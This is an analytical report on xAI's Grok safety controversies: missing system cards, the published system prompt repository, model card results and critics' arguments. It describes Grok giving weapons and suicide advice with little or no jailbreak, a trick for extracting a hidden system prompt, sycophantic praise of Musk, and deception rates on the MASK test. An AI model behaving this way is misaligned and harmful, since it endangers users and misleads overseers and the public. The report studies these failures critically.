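Read's argument works best when the control is easy to spot. AI Futures Project's *Make The Prompt Public* pointed out that a company with a long-term plan to manipulate opinion could build the slant in through fine-tuning. The result would be subtler than Grok's obsession, and a rule requiring companies to publish their prompts would not catch it. The paper called publishing the whole training process impractical. It instead asked companies to release their "spec", the document that sets out the values they are trying to instil, and said that OpenAI and Anthropic had more or less done so already. Outsiders could compare a model's answers with a published spec, though the spec can't prove that the company trained the model on those values and no others.

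## What did OpenAI and Anthropic researchers object to in July 2025?

Willison noted on 10 July 2025, the day after the launch of Grok 4, that the model had no system card. By 17 July two safety researchers at rival companies, Samuel Marks of Anthropic and Boaz Barak of OpenAI, had criticised xAI for the omission on X. Both objected chiefly that xAI had released one of the world's most capable models without showing whether it had tested the model for serious dangers. Some press reports wrongly implied that they were mainly reacting to Grok's praise of Hitler that month, though that incident was probably why so many people were listening.

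### What Marks and Barak wrote

Marks probably posted first, on 13 July, judging by the number in the address of his post, which KnowTechie's *Top AI researchers warn against xAI’s ‘reckless’ safety culture* links to. He wrote that "xAI launched Grok 4 without any documentation of their safety testing", as quoted in Al-Sibai's *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified by Elon Musk’s “Reckless” and “Completely Irresponsible” Grok Scandal*. He called this "reckless" and a break with the practices of other major AI labs. Nolan (2025) reports in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports* that Marks also said Grok 4 was already behaving in ways xAI had not documented, such as searching for Musk's views before answering political questions.

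Barak is a Harvard computer scientist on leave to work on safety at OpenAI. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #125*, an edition of his weekly newsletter, reprints his thread nearly in full. Barak began by saying that he appreciated xAI's scientists and engineers, but that "the way safety was handled is completely irresponsible". He could not believe he was saying it, he wrote, but "mechahitler" was "the smallest problem". The larger ones were these:

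- xAI had published no system card, and no information about any safety tests or dangerous-capability evaluations.
- It was unclear whether xAI had done any safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. The model gave advice on chemical weapons, drugs and suicide methods.
- Grok's new "companion mode" took the worst existing problems of emotional dependence on chatbots and tried to amplify them.

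Some press coverage got these statements wrong. Storyboard18's *OpenAI and Anthropic warn* (2025) attributes the sentence about missing documentation to Barak, but Al-Sibai attributes it to Marks. Nolan also credits Marks with "reckless", and the sentence does not appear in Barak's thread as Mowshowitz prints it. So Marks wrote "reckless" and Barak wrote "completely irresponsible". Al-Sibai also wrongly writes that Barak called "the scandal" irresponsible, when he was describing how xAI handled safety.

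An OpenAI employee and an Anthropic employee each posted under his own name, and neither claimed to speak for his company. Headlines saying the companies were "horrified" or had issued a warning are therefore also exaggerated.

Readers would have learned little about the July incident from a Grok 4 system card, because the bot was running on Grok 3 at the time. Mowshowitz's *No Grok No*, written before Grok 4 launched, treated the incident and the new model separately.

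Barak argued that "mundane" AI safety problems, such as hateful posts, in many cases exercise the same "muscles" as catastrophic ones, such as those involving weapons. Both require developers to evaluate models for risks, be open about the results, research remedies and monitor the product after release. He argued that an industry that doesn't practise on small problems now will be badly prepared for bigger ones.

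This is plausible as a claim about the company's habits, since a company whose bot could post about Hitler for hours in front of millions of people would probably also be slow to notice one user quietly getting help with a poison. It is less convincing as a claim about skills, because finding out whether a model could help someone grow a pathogen takes biologists and careful experiments, and a company could do that well while moderating its chatbot badly.

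### The promises behind the criticism

Two sets of voluntary promises had helped make system cards normal practice among the leading American developers, and Nolan describes xAI's part in each.

At a White House meeting in July 2023, several companies promised to publish reports on every major public release more powerful than the best existing models. xAI did not publicly agree to that, but in May 2024 it joined other developers in making the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at an international summit in Seoul. These included promises to disclose what a model can do and which uses are inappropriate, and to be transparent about risk assessments and their outcomes.

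That description doesn't require a document called a system card, and xAI had disclosed some information about Grok 4's abilities. At the launch, it advertised results on Humanity's Last Exam, a test that nearly 1,000 experts wrote on more than 100 subjects. According to xAI figures reported by Scientific American, the model scored 25.4 per cent unaided, 38.6 per cent with tools such as web search, and 44.4 per cent in a "Heavy" version that runs several AI agents together. xAI had also described broadly how Grok 4 works, but it withheld the training methods and training data, among other things, according to *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter.

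What xAI had not published was anything about risk. It had kept the part of the Seoul promise that doubles as advertising.

The same scores would have made it hard for xAI to argue that Grok 4 was too minor to need a report. Google's best model scored 26.9 per cent on the exam with tools, and OpenAI's o3 scored 24.9. The Grok figures came from xAI's own testing and had not yet appeared on the exam's public leaderboard, but independent rankings also placed Grok 4 among the leading models.

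xAI was behind on a promise of its own too. On 10 February 2025 it had published a draft risk-management framework, a plan for handling severe dangers from its models, and said that an updated version would follow within three months. By the middle of July the update was about two months late.

Some people on LessWrong who worry a great deal about catastrophic risk thought critics were judging companies by the wrong standard. They argued that companies' frameworks and test reports have little effect on what the companies do, and that some amount to propaganda. They thought a company's lobbying for or against regulation mattered more, and that leaving out a useless report was not a serious wrong. Others replied that the reports still show whether a company looks for danger and admits what it finds. One of the sceptics agreed that breaking a commitment was bad, even if what the company had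 promised was worth little.

That concession is enough for most of Marks's case. He needed to show only that xAI had told the public less than its competitors did and less than it had promised in Seoul, not that a system card would have made Grok 4 safer. Nobody could enforce the Seoul promises, but California has since passed a transparency law for the most advanced models, and in December 2025 xAI (2025) published a framework that it says complies with the law.

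### Hendrycks's reply

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and advises xAI, defended the company on X. He wrote that it was "false" to say xAI had done no dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can help someone cause severe harm, for example by making a biological weapon. He gave no results. xAI did not answer Nolan's questions about whether a system card existed or would be published.

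Hendrycks's reply contradicts only part of the criticism. Barak had complained that there was no information about such tests, and Hendrycks disclosed only that some had taken place. Marks had made the broader claim, in a post that Al-Sibai quotes, that other companies "at least do something, anything to assess safety pre-deployment and document findings", whereas xAI does not. If Hendrycks was right, Marks was wrong that xAI had done no assessment but still right that it had not documented its findings.

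Marks asked about the tests that Hendrycks mentioned, including which ones xAI had run, whether it had run them properly, and whether the results called for extra safeguards. The answers matter because an evaluation can be too easy for a dangerous model to stand out, or the testers may not try very hard to draw out what the model knows. A well-run evaluation might also find that the model is dangerous, in which case the testing would not be reassuring unless xAI acted on the results.

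As an adviser to xAI, Hendrycks was in a better position than the critics to know what the company had done, but he also had a reason to defend it. No evidence has emerged that he was wrong. xAI could have largely settled the matter by publishing even a short summary of the results.

His answer also did not address safety training. Barak was asking whether xAI had trained Grok 4 to refuse harmful requests, and a capability evaluation only measures what a model is able to do. A developer could carefully run every available capability test and still release a model that helps anyone who asks.

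### The LessWrong test

The most detailed public evidence that Grok 4 did this came from an anonymous LessWrong user, who tested it on 10 and 11 July, right after the launch, and published the results as *xAI's Grok 4 has no meaningful safety guardrails*. Grok 4 gave the tester kinds of help that a chatbot should refuse, on subjects that, according to Mowshowitz, included chemical and nuclear weapons, plague, suicide methods and extremist propaganda. In at least one case the model identified the request as dangerous and illegal but still gave a long answer.

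With enough trickery, a determined user can jailbreak any major chatbot, meaning get past its safeguards. The tester avoided sophisticated techniques and mostly just asked, and so concluded that Grok 4 had "no jail to break out of". In updates on 15 and 16 July, the tester described added filters and contact with xAI. Mowshowitz thought the filters were very basic and wrote that they did not stop even the approaches described in the post.

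This test supports Barak's claim about harmful advice fairly well. The requests were simple enough for other people to try, and a model with working safeguards should have refused nearly all of them. But only one person ran the test, over two days, and an expert would have to judge whether Grok's frightening instructions would actually work.

The tester also inferred that xAI had done little serious red-teaming, which means attacking its own model before release to find weaknesses. That is a reasonable guess, but the model's answers alone can't confirm it. xAI might have found the problem and launched anyway to stay on schedule, or it might have intended separate filters to catch such requests and the filters failed. Both possibilities would reflect badly on xAI, but they would require different fixes.

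Some people responded that all of this is available on Google. Mowshowitz answered that this misses the point, and that a chatbot with no check on helping with suicide would get someone killed unless xAI fixed it quickly. His answer is stronger for suicide than for weapons, because a person in crisis may act on the first thing they find, so even a small obstacle can matter. For weapons, how much a chatbot adds to a web search depends on the quality of its answers, which a published capability evaluation would help outsiders judge.

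Barak made a pointed comparison with R1, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. R1 is easy to jailbreak, he wrote, but it "at least sometimes requires jailbreak". He added that DeepSeek releases its model for others to download and xAI does not release Grok, so outsiders can study R1 for themselves in ways they could not study Grok 4. (Al-Sibai counts DeepSeek among the developers he praised for publishing system cards. In the thread he names only OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.)

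### The companion characters

The complaint about companions is different because publishing a system card would not have resolved it. xAI had just added animated characters to the Grok app for users to talk to. The best known was Ani, a flirtatious anime-style young woman whom Mowshowitz calls a "codependent AI girlfriend".

Barak worried about emotional dependence. People already grow attached to chatbots that were never meant for it, and xAI was building attachment into its product. Mowshowitz had read the reported instructions behind Ani and told his readers not to use it. He did not object to all AI companions, and thought a company could make ones that build people's confidence and social skills. He also saw why xAI might want Ani, since it attracted money and attention. A Musk fan account soon boasted that Grok led the productivity chart in Japan's App Store.

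In July 2025, Barak's claim was a prediction based on the design of a product that was days old. His word "tries" also implies that xAI wanted users to become dependent. It may simply have wanted them to keep coming back, though the two aims are hard to tell apart in practice.

Later testing supports at least the general concern. Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that reviews technology for families, examined the Grok app, the website and the bot on X. Its *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) rated Grok's overall risk "Unacceptable" and criticised Grok's poor age checks. Apple's store listed the app, including the companions, as suitable from the age of 13. The "Unacceptable" rating covers the whole product, so it doesn't measure how much harm the companions did.

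### Criticism from competitors

Barak wrote that he had not wanted to post about Grok's safety because he works at a competitor, "but it's not about competition". Readers can't verify that. OpenAI stood to gain if people thought of Grok as the dangerous chatbot, especially since Altman was telling the public at around the same time that OpenAI would delay an open-weight model, one that anyone can download, to run more safety tests.

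Other people could check most of his claims, so his motive matters little for those. Willison and DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, neither of them a rival developer, also found no model card, and the LessWrong tester documented the harmful advice.

Competition is more likely to affect what a critic leaves out. Barak wrote that every other frontier lab "at the very least publishes a model card with some evaluations". This overstated the other labs' record, especially that of his employer, OpenAI. In April 2025 OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro before publishing its card. Barak's thread, as Mowshowitz reprints it, mentions neither lapse. Marks was more candid and acknowledged in general terms that Google and OpenAI "have issues".

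OpenAI was not especially open about its safety work in general, either. Calvin French-Owen, who had left the company three weeks earlier after a year there, wrote that many people at OpenAI worked on safety, more than outsiders might guess, but that most of their work went unpublished. He thought the company "really should do more to get it out there". His account also helps xAI's case a little, since it shows that a developer can do safety work without publishing it.

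The cases still differ. OpenAI skipped a model card for GPT-4.1, which it considered secondary, and Google was late with one for a leading model. xAI could not have used OpenAI's excuse for Grok 4, which it was promoting as the best model in the world, and Nolan found no publicly disclosed safety testing for Grok 4 or earlier versions of Grok. When xAI eventually published its first model card, AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* called it disappointing.

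Steven Adler, an independent researcher who used to work on safety at OpenAI, had no employer's product to promote. He told TechCrunch that he was concerned when any company in the industry didn't follow standard practices such as publishing the results of dangerous-capability evaluations, and that governments and the public deserved to know how developers were handling the risks. His complaint is nearly the same as Barak's and Marks's, but it also applies to GPT-4.1.

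### Carelessness or an unsolved problem

Mowshowitz praised Barak for speaking up but thought him "entirely too generous". He considered the measures Barak wanted obviously necessary but clearly not enough, and he said the same of what OpenAI was doing.

The writer Sarah Constantin distinguished between two explanations for Grok calling itself MechaHitler, which helps to explain this disagreement. xAI may not have been careful enough to prevent it, or nobody may know how to guarantee that a model will never do such a thing, whatever its users try, and both could be true. If xAI was careless, boycotts and bad publicity should deal with the problem, and there is no deeper lesson about AI. If nobody knows how to prevent such behavior reliably, the sensible responses would be more research and more caution about relying on AI wherever mistakes have serious consequences.

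Mowshowitz thought that making a model behave reliably in every situation was an unsolved problem that would become more important as models improved. But he also thought the problem was "not this hard" and that xAI had acted irresponsibly. The record of other developers supports his view, since their chatbots also faced plenty of trolls and none had produced anything quite like Grok's output on 8 July. Unlike Grok, however, none of those chatbots replied publicly to anyone on X who tagged it.

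When asked for its surname, the Heavy version of Grok 4 answered "Hitler". Hunter Ash, an X user, predicted that the MechaHitler meme would be hard to get rid of, because thousands of articles now linked Grok to it and later models would learn from those articles. The economist Tyler Cowen concluded that people should talk less about such episodes, and about AI doom in general, since future AIs will read what they write.

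Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long said that advanced AI could kill everyone, thought this blamed the wrong people. He compared Grok to an aeroplane that searches the internet and explodes if anyone has called it unsafe. He argued that people online will always say foolish and hostile things, so any safety plan that depends on their not doing so is a bad one.

Mowshowitz admitted that the effect Cowen described was real, and the surname episode is a small example of it. But Cowen's conclusion is of little use as practical advice, because journalists were never going to stop reporting that a chatbot had called itself Hitler. xAI could change how Grok responded to those reports much more easily than it could change what people published online.

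## What could outsiders learn from the published Grok prompts?

From mid-May 2025, anyone could read instructions xAI had written for Grok and see when the company posted a change. Readers learned a good deal about how xAI wanted the chatbot to behave, but they could not confirm that Grok received the same text. By xAI's own account, Grok received different instructions during the July incident. By September 2026, the company had not updated the prompt repository for ten months.

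### The promises of May 2025

xAI made three promises in its statement of 15 May, which CNBC sets out. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, where the public could review every change. It would introduce "additional checks and measures" to stop employees changing the prompts without a review. It would also staff a team around the clock to deal with bad answers that its automated systems had missed. Engadget adds that the public would be able to give feedback on each change.

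Outsiders could check only xAI's promise to publish the prompts. GitHub shows when xAI posted a new version of a file and which words changed, but not who at xAI approved the change, if anyone did. The monitoring team's work is even harder to check, because people on X can see at most how long bad posts stay up.

Anthropic had been publishing the prompts for its Claude apps since August 2024, according to the Future of Life Institute, so Neowin (2025) gave xAI too much credit by calling this the first time a frontier AI company had made such prompts public. xAI's version did have some advantages. It was on GitHub, where readers can compare two versions of a file line by line, and its licence lets anyone reuse the text if they share their own version on the same terms.

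### What the first prompts said

*Grok 系统提示词最新完整版* lists four products covered by the files xAI published on 16 May: the Grok 3 chat assistant, the DeepSearch research feature, the "Grok Explain" feature on X, and the Grok bot on X. xAI opened the repository two days after the "white genocide" edit and did not include the wording of that edit.

In the line that attracted the most attention, xAI told Grok that it was "extremely skeptical", a phrase that *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts* put in its subheading. xAI also told Grok that it did not "blindly defer to mainstream authority or media" and that it held firmly to truth-seeking and neutrality.

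The instruction to be extremely sceptical applied in principle to everything Grok reads, but the passage singles out only mainstream sources. This gave Grok a specific reason to discount a newspaper but only a general one to discount a troll on X, where many of the posts it routinely reads are by anonymous strangers.

Because the prompts were public, outsiders could follow how xAI changed its instructions about the media. On 8 July, Fortune (2025) compared the May wording with xAI's newest version, which told Grok to assume that "subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased". This instruction is stronger because it told Grok what to conclude about the media's opinions before it had read them. Under the May wording, Grok could avoid deferring blindly to a newspaper and still find it convincing. After the July incident, xAI changed the wording again, and The Decoder reported that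 Grok now had to assume bias on X as well as in the media. This sensible correction suggests that xAI had come to see the posts Grok was reading as part of the problem.

In another passage, xAI told Grok to treat the results "in the response above" as a first-pass internet search, and warned that these results "are NOT your beliefs". So xAI's software had apparently already produced one response before the model wrote the reply that people saw. This looks a little like Colin Fraser's theory that a hidden system wrote an analysis for Grok, though it doesn't show that he was right about the cause of the May incident. The passage shows that the bot's answers went through more than one stage, and a fault could enter at any of them.

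The files are also templates, which software fills in before sending the text to the model. In the chat assistant's file, the line about searching the web is included only if search is on, and the lines about remembering past conversations only if memory is on. Even with an up-to-date file, a reader would therefore need to know the settings to work out exactly what Grok received in a particular conversation.

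### The missing lines of July

The repository was little help in explaining the July incident and may have misled people. On 10 July Willison read the published prompt, and his "best guess" at the root of the problem was the recently added lines about media bias and politically incorrect claims, which were the obvious candidates.

Then xAI apologised and blamed other instructions, including one telling Grok that it was not afraid to offend "people who are politically correct". Willison (2025), in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, pointed out that this text does not appear in the history of the published prompts. He recommended that xAI update the repository automatically whenever a new prompt went live, because the manual process was "clearly not adequate for the job".

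He was right about the manual process. It depends on someone at xAI remembering to post each change, and outsiders can't tell when someone forgets. But automatic updates might not have revealed the fault behind Grok's praise of Hitler. If upstream software added the bad instructions, as xAI said, a system that copied the official prompt files to GitHub would have missed them. To catch the fault, xAI would have had to publish the instructions after its software had added to them. That is harder because by then they are mixed with users' posts, but the company could publish the parts it wrote and leave out the rest.

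The retired instructions had presumably been live at some earlier point, but xAI has not said whether it retired them before or after 16 May. If it retired them before then, the older versions in the repository would not be expected to contain them, but if it did so later, the published prompt had already been incomplete for some time before anything went visibly wrong.

xAI did not post the lines while they were live in July. Willison would have had even less information without the repository. But people may treat a partial record as complete and look for the cause of a problem only among the lines they can see.

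### Musk's opinions and the missing surname

The repository was much more useful to outsiders a week later. Soon after Grok 4's launch, users noticed that it sometimes looked up Elon Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions. In one case, it searched X for posts from Musk's account that mentioned Israel, Palestine, Hamas or Gaza. An obvious suspicion was that xAI had instructed Grok to check Musk's views.

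The prompt told Grok to look for sources representing all sides of a controversial question, according to *New Grok AI model surprises experts by checking Elon Musk’s views*. It did not tell Grok to look for Musk's views. Willison therefore suggested that the model had inferred that it should do so from the facts that xAI had built it and that Musk owned xAI.

On 15 July xAI gave nearly the same explanation in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) in *xAI*, a short post on his blog. According to xAI, when someone asked Grok "What do you think?", the model reasoned that as an AI it had no opinion. Because it identified itself as xAI's Grok 4, it searched for what xAI or Musk had said and aligned itself with the company. The statement also said that Grok 4 had found the "MechaHitler" surname on the web.

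xAI said that it had changed the prompts to fix both problems and had posted the changes on GitHub. Willison linked to them. For the problem with Musk, the company added a line saying that answers must come from Grok's "independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or "past Grok". For the surname, it told Grok that third-party sources "cannot be trusted" about its own identity, behaviour or preferences, and that it should avoid searching in these cases. xAI later added the words "even when asked", probably because users could still get Grok to search for itself by requesting it.

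xAI described a fault, and readers could see the exact words meant to fix it and try the same questions again, which is roughly what the company had promised in May. They could also see that xAI had needed a second attempt. The Decoder added the new prompt to its article *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) the same day.

Being open was also easy in this case. Users had already found both faults, and both came from the model using a search engine badly, which is much less embarrassing for a company than an employee secretly editing the prompt. In May and July, when xAI's own instructions were at fault, the company did not add them to the repository.

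*Don't Change My View* (2025), a paper on auditing chatbots for ideological bias, uses a published Grok 4 prompt as the neutral baseline for one of its experiments. The version it prints includes the July instruction to trust "your own knowledge and values" on questions of identity, and another to reject any "inappropriate or vulgar" earlier Grok output that appears in search results. Studies like this need a real prompt, and most large developers don't provide one. The paper describes the text as the prompt "as deployed by xAI", but no outsider can be sure that it is.

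### Did Grok 4 Heavy hide its prompt?

If a company doesn't publish its prompt, people can try asking the chatbot for it. The answer may be invented, but if several people get the same text by different methods, it is probably real. Outsiders can also use this approach to check a published prompt against the live one.

In July it briefly looked as if xAI had blocked users from seeing the system prompt of its most expensive product, Grok 4 Heavy, which cost $300 a month. The model replied to an anonymous user that it could not show the prompt, and when the user asked whether it had explicit instructions not to, it answered yes. Sometimes it began to print parts of the prompt and then stopped, as though another system had cut it off. The AI researcher Jeremy Howard passed on the report, and Willison published it on 12 July.

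Howard also had a screenshot of a post in which xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin defended open prompts, apparently in response to criticism of the February edit. "We do not protect our system prompts for a reason", he wrote, explaining that users should be able to see what xAI was asking Grok to do. He had since deleted the post. That made the Heavy report look worse, but he doesn't seem to have said why he deleted it, and there are many possible reasons.

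Willison later added two corrections to his article. In the first, he wrote that the refusal might have been an interface bug, because Grok's prompt apparently contains XML tags (labels in angle brackets) that the web page failed to display properly. Another user had got a long passage out of Heavy by asking it to replace the brackets with underscores. Willison then warned that this passage might not be Heavy's own prompt, because Heavy can search the web and might have found and printed the ordinary Grok 4 prompt.

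The episode is poor evidence either that xAI was hiding anything or that Heavy's prompt was open. A display fault would explain the missing text fairly well, and Grok's "yes" is weak evidence because chatbots often agree with an explanation that the user has suggested. Willison concluded that it was impossible to tell without knowing more about how Heavy produces its answers. xAI could have settled the question by publishing a prompt file for Heavy and confirming that it was the one in use.

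### Behaviour that the prompt did not explain

In November 2025 the Grok bot on X began to praise Musk absurdly. Its posts described him as the "undisputed pinnacle of holistic fitness", fitter than LeBron James and smarter than Albert Einstein, according to Engadget's *Elon Musk blames 'adversarial prompting' after Grok spewed embarrassing, sycophantic praise*. Musk said users had tricked the bot through "adversarial prompting". xAI deleted many of the posts.

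The new text in the repository did not clearly explain the praise, even though xAI had updated it only three days earlier, according to The Verge's *Grok’s Elon Musk worship is getting weird*. One addition even told Grok not to base its answers on beliefs stated by Musk or xAI, much like the line xAI had given Grok 4 in July. The private chatbot, meanwhile, said that James had a significantly better physique than Musk.

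Outsiders can't tell from the published prompt which of several possible explanations is right. The live prompt might have differed from the public one, or software might have added something to it, as xAI said had happened in July. The bot might have been reading a lot of posts that flattered Musk. Users might have asked leading questions, as Musk claimed. Or xAI might have trained the model in a way that favoured its owner. The difference between the bot and the private chatbot is evidence against training as the cause if both were running the same model, but outsiders don't know whether they were.

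Some of these gaps would remain even if xAI maintained the repository perfectly. In the surname case, nobody had written "Hitler" into the prompt, and readers of a prompt can't see which pages and posts a search will return.

Training is even harder for outsiders to see. Ian Bicking, whose comment Willison added to his July article, thought it "very credulous" to blame Grok's behaviour on a change in its prompt, since a small edit could not push other models into racism and Nazism. Even if the edit had unlocked the behaviour, he argued, that showed xAI took a looser approach to safety than its competitors. He didn't report testing other models with the same prompt, so his comparison is an impression, though a reasonable one. In any case, readers can't tell from a prompt's text how well the model will handle it.

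A published prompt can still help outsiders criticise the developer's choices, because a company cannot easily disown text it posted itself. In January 2026, during a scandal over sexualised images made with Grok, reporters read the safety rules in the repository. *Grok assumes users seeking images of underage girls have "good intent"* reports that these rules had the highest priority and forbade Grok to help anyone who clearly meant to create or share child sexual abuse material. They also told it to "assume good intent" and to avoid "worst-case assumptions without evidence" when users asked for images of young women.

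The reporters argued that this made abusive images more likely. That is plausible, though outsiders can't tell from the text what other filters xAI applied to images. The reporters also noted that xAI had last updated the rules two months earlier. xAI might have left them alone during the scandal, or tightened the live version without posting the change.

### An outdated repository

xAI updated the repository irregularly in 2025 and then seems to have stopped. A copy of xAI's GitHub page from late October 2025 gives 2 September as the date of the last update to the prompts. The next copy, from 23 September 2026, when the page carried the company's new name, SpaceXAI, gives 18 November 2025.

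The company still used GitHub for other projects. The same page shows that it updated the code for X's recommendation feed and for Grok Build, its programming tool, on 10 September 2026. *grok-prompts by xai-org*, a page on SourcePulse, which tracks software projects, supports the November date. The page describes the repository as "actively updated", but SourcePulse's automatic check in late May 2026 found that the last change was six months old.

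In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute wrote that xAI "regularly releases" the full text of its prompts. That description was fair, if generous, but it is now out of date. xAI is very unlikely to have gone ten months without changing a prompt, because it released new models in that time and a new model normally needs at least some new instructions. By April 2026 people could read the prompt for Grok 4.2 in *System Prompts Leaks*, an unofficial collection of text that users had extracted from chatbots. Willison wrote that month that Anthropic was the only major lab publishing the prompts for its chat products. He had followed xAI's repository closely in 2025, so he had probably stopped counting xAI, though he doesn't say so.

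The promised public feedback also seems to have had little effect. People were still commenting on the prompts after xAI had stopped updating them. Between the two copies of the GitHub page, unresolved comments rose from 46 to 66, and proposed edits from outsiders that xAI had neither accepted nor rejected rose from 25 to 27. These figures leave out anything that xAI dealt with and closed.

Even when it was current, the repository was incomplete. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute counted five sets of prompts: those for Grok 4, Grok 3, the Explain feature and the bot on X, and a short text that xAI's software places before requests from businesses using its models. Publishing that short text is welcome, since customers would otherwise never see it. The list has no separate entry for Grok 4 Heavy, and none for the companions and other characters in the Grok app.

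Some of the characters' prompts became public by accident when Grok's website exposed them, as 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* reported. They included prompts for the anime companion Ani, a "therapist", a "doctor", and a character instructed to convince users that a secret global cabal controls the world. xAI presumably wrote that last prompt as entertainment, but it is a much more direct instruction to mislead people than anything known from the published files. A parent or regulator reading the repository would not have learned that it existed.

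xAI published Grok Build's code in a separate repository in July 2026, after users discovered that the program was uploading every file in a directory to the company's servers, according to The Decoder's *xAI open-sources "Grok-Build" on GitHub after massive data breach*. As in May 2025, xAI became more open only after a scandal. Willison found the tool's main system prompt among the files, along with a prompt for the subordinate agents it can start. xAI released the code all at once, so the repository doesn't show earlier versions of the prompts.

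Unlike the published Grok prompts, the public code for Grok Build lets a programmer run the program and see how it puts its instructions together before sending them to a model. xAI's servers could still add something afterwards, but users can avoid that by connecting the program to a model they run themselves. Nobody outside xAI can run the Grok bot on X, where both incidents took place, and inspect it this way.

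## What did xAI change after the criticism?

xAI began publishing the kind of safety documents that its critics had asked for. On 20 August 2025, six weeks after releasing Grok 4 without a system card, the company issued a card for that model and a finished version of its risk-management framework. Both are marked "last updated" on that date, which leaves room for an earlier version, but AI Lab Watch wrote soon afterwards that the card was xAI's first. xAI has since published cards for at least five more models. In none of these documents does it say who must approve a change to a live system prompt or what tests the change must pass, although by its own account an unapproved change caused the May incident.

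### A framework three months late

The framework was overdue before either incident. On 13 May, the day before the "white genocide" replies began, Wiggers (2025) reported in *xAI's promised safety report is MIA* that xAI had missed the deadline it set in its February draft. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, had noticed the missed deadline.

The draft's rules also applied only to "future models not currently in development" (xAI, 2025). In December, xAI disclosed that Grok 4 had begun training in about September 2024. On a literal reading, xAI could therefore release Grok 4 without breaking any of the draft's rules. The August version does not have this limit.

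In that version, xAI (2025) addresses the risk that people use a model to do great harm, for example with a biological weapon, and the risk that humans lose control of a model. It set one numerical condition for each. Before release, a model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. It must also lie less than half the time on MASK, a 1,000-question test that compares a model's answers under pressure to lie with its answers to neutral questions. xAI set no condition for political bias or hateful posts.

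AI Lab Watch objected that MASK has almost nothing to do with the catastrophic failures that the second condition is meant to prevent. The condition is also very lenient, since Grok 4 passed despite giving dishonest answers to 43 per cent of the questions. When xAI tested Grok 4.1 in November, the version that reasons before answering gave dishonest answers to 49 per cent, just inside the limit.

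xAI also presented the bot's public presence on X as a safety advantage, because staff can watch its replies and respond rapidly. It wrote this six weeks after an incident in which, by its own account, a faulty update had stayed live for 16 hours. Elsewhere in the framework it said that its models show no high levels of "concerning propensities" in real-world use. By these it mainly meant deception and sycophancy, the tendency to go along with whatever a user believes. That is hard to square with Musk's remark that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" in July.

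### The Grok 4 card

xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) gave critics much of the missing information. xAI sent Grok thousands of requests with clear criminal intent and reported that it complied with almost none, even when the request included a jailbreak. When Grok worked as an agent, able to use software tools to carry out a job in several steps, it complied with 14 per cent of malicious tasks.

In dangerous-capability evaluations, Grok 4 with its safeguards off scored 60 per cent on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, compared with 22 per cent for human experts. xAI said it had responded by adding filters that block detailed help with biological and chemical weapons.

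These figures describe Grok 4 as it was in August, with a refusal policy in its system prompt, so they don't contradict the LessWrong user who easily got dangerous help from it in July. xAI didn't say in the card whether it had run the tests before the launch, so the card only partly supports Dan Hendrycks's claim in July that such tests existed. xAI described the refusal tests as covering six languages, but it admitted in its *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) that, because of an error, the earlier results came from the English requests alone.

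xAI also tested Grok 4 for political bias. It asked pairs of mirrored questions, such as whether conservatives are more violent than liberals and whether liberals are more violent than conservatives. A second model compared the two answers for differences in tone, hedging and moral language, and scored each pair 0, 0.5 or 1. Grok averaged 0.36. It would get that score if, for example, about seven pairs in ten showed some bias and the rest showed none.

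This test would probably not have caught the July posts. It checks whether Grok treats two sides alike, so a model that insulted both equally would get a perfect score. xAI cited Grok's presence on X as a reason for measuring bias, but reported the result only for the version it sells to businesses and developers. The Grok bot on X has its own prompt. The card has no figure for hateful output. Its refusal tests concern crimes, and antisemitic abuse is often legal in the United States, so those tests may not cover it.

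xAI's "primary safeguard" against deception, bias and manipulation was a set of instructions in Grok's system prompt. xAI wrote that adding them sharply lowered both deception and bias, though it gave no figures for Grok without them. Anyone who can edit the prompt can therefore weaken the safeguards, which makes an unauthorised edit like the one in May more dangerous.

A bias score that depends on the prompt may also stop being accurate once xAI edits that prompt again. According to the data blog FlowingData (2025), a New York Times analysis found that by 11 July xAI's updates had shifted Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions and to the left on about a third.

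### Cards for later models

xAI has become quicker at publishing cards, but it has not reported the same things each time.

| Model | In use by | Date on card | Dishonesty on MASK | Political bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 43% | 0.36 out of 1 |
| Grok 4.1 | 17 November 2025 | 17 November 2025 | 46–49% | Not reported |
| Grok 4.20 | Early March 2026 | 7 April 2026 | 27% | Not reported |
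| Grok 4.5 | 8 July 2026 | 14 July 2026 | 0.67%, revised test | 20.4%, different test |
| Grok 4.6 | 13 August 2026 | 12 August 2026 | 1.90%, revised test | Not reported |

xAI repeated its Grok 4 mistake almost exactly a year later by launching Grok 4.5 without a model card. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the launch on 8 July, and Park's *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6* (2026) pointed out that the card was missing. xAI's card is dated six days after the launch, compared with a delay of six weeks in 2025.

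It is less clear whether Grok 4.6 shipped with a card. Forkast's *Grok 4.6 Matches GPT-5.6 Sol on Composite Intelligence* (2026) reported on 13 August that this model had also shipped without one, but xAI's card is dated 12 August. xAI may have posted the card after that date, or Forkast may have missed it.

Grok 4.5 scored much lower on dishonesty than Grok 4.20, partly because xAI changed how it measures dishonesty. xAI explains in its *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) that it no longer counts an answer as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role. That may well be a fairer test, but nobody can tell from the published figures how much more honest the model became.

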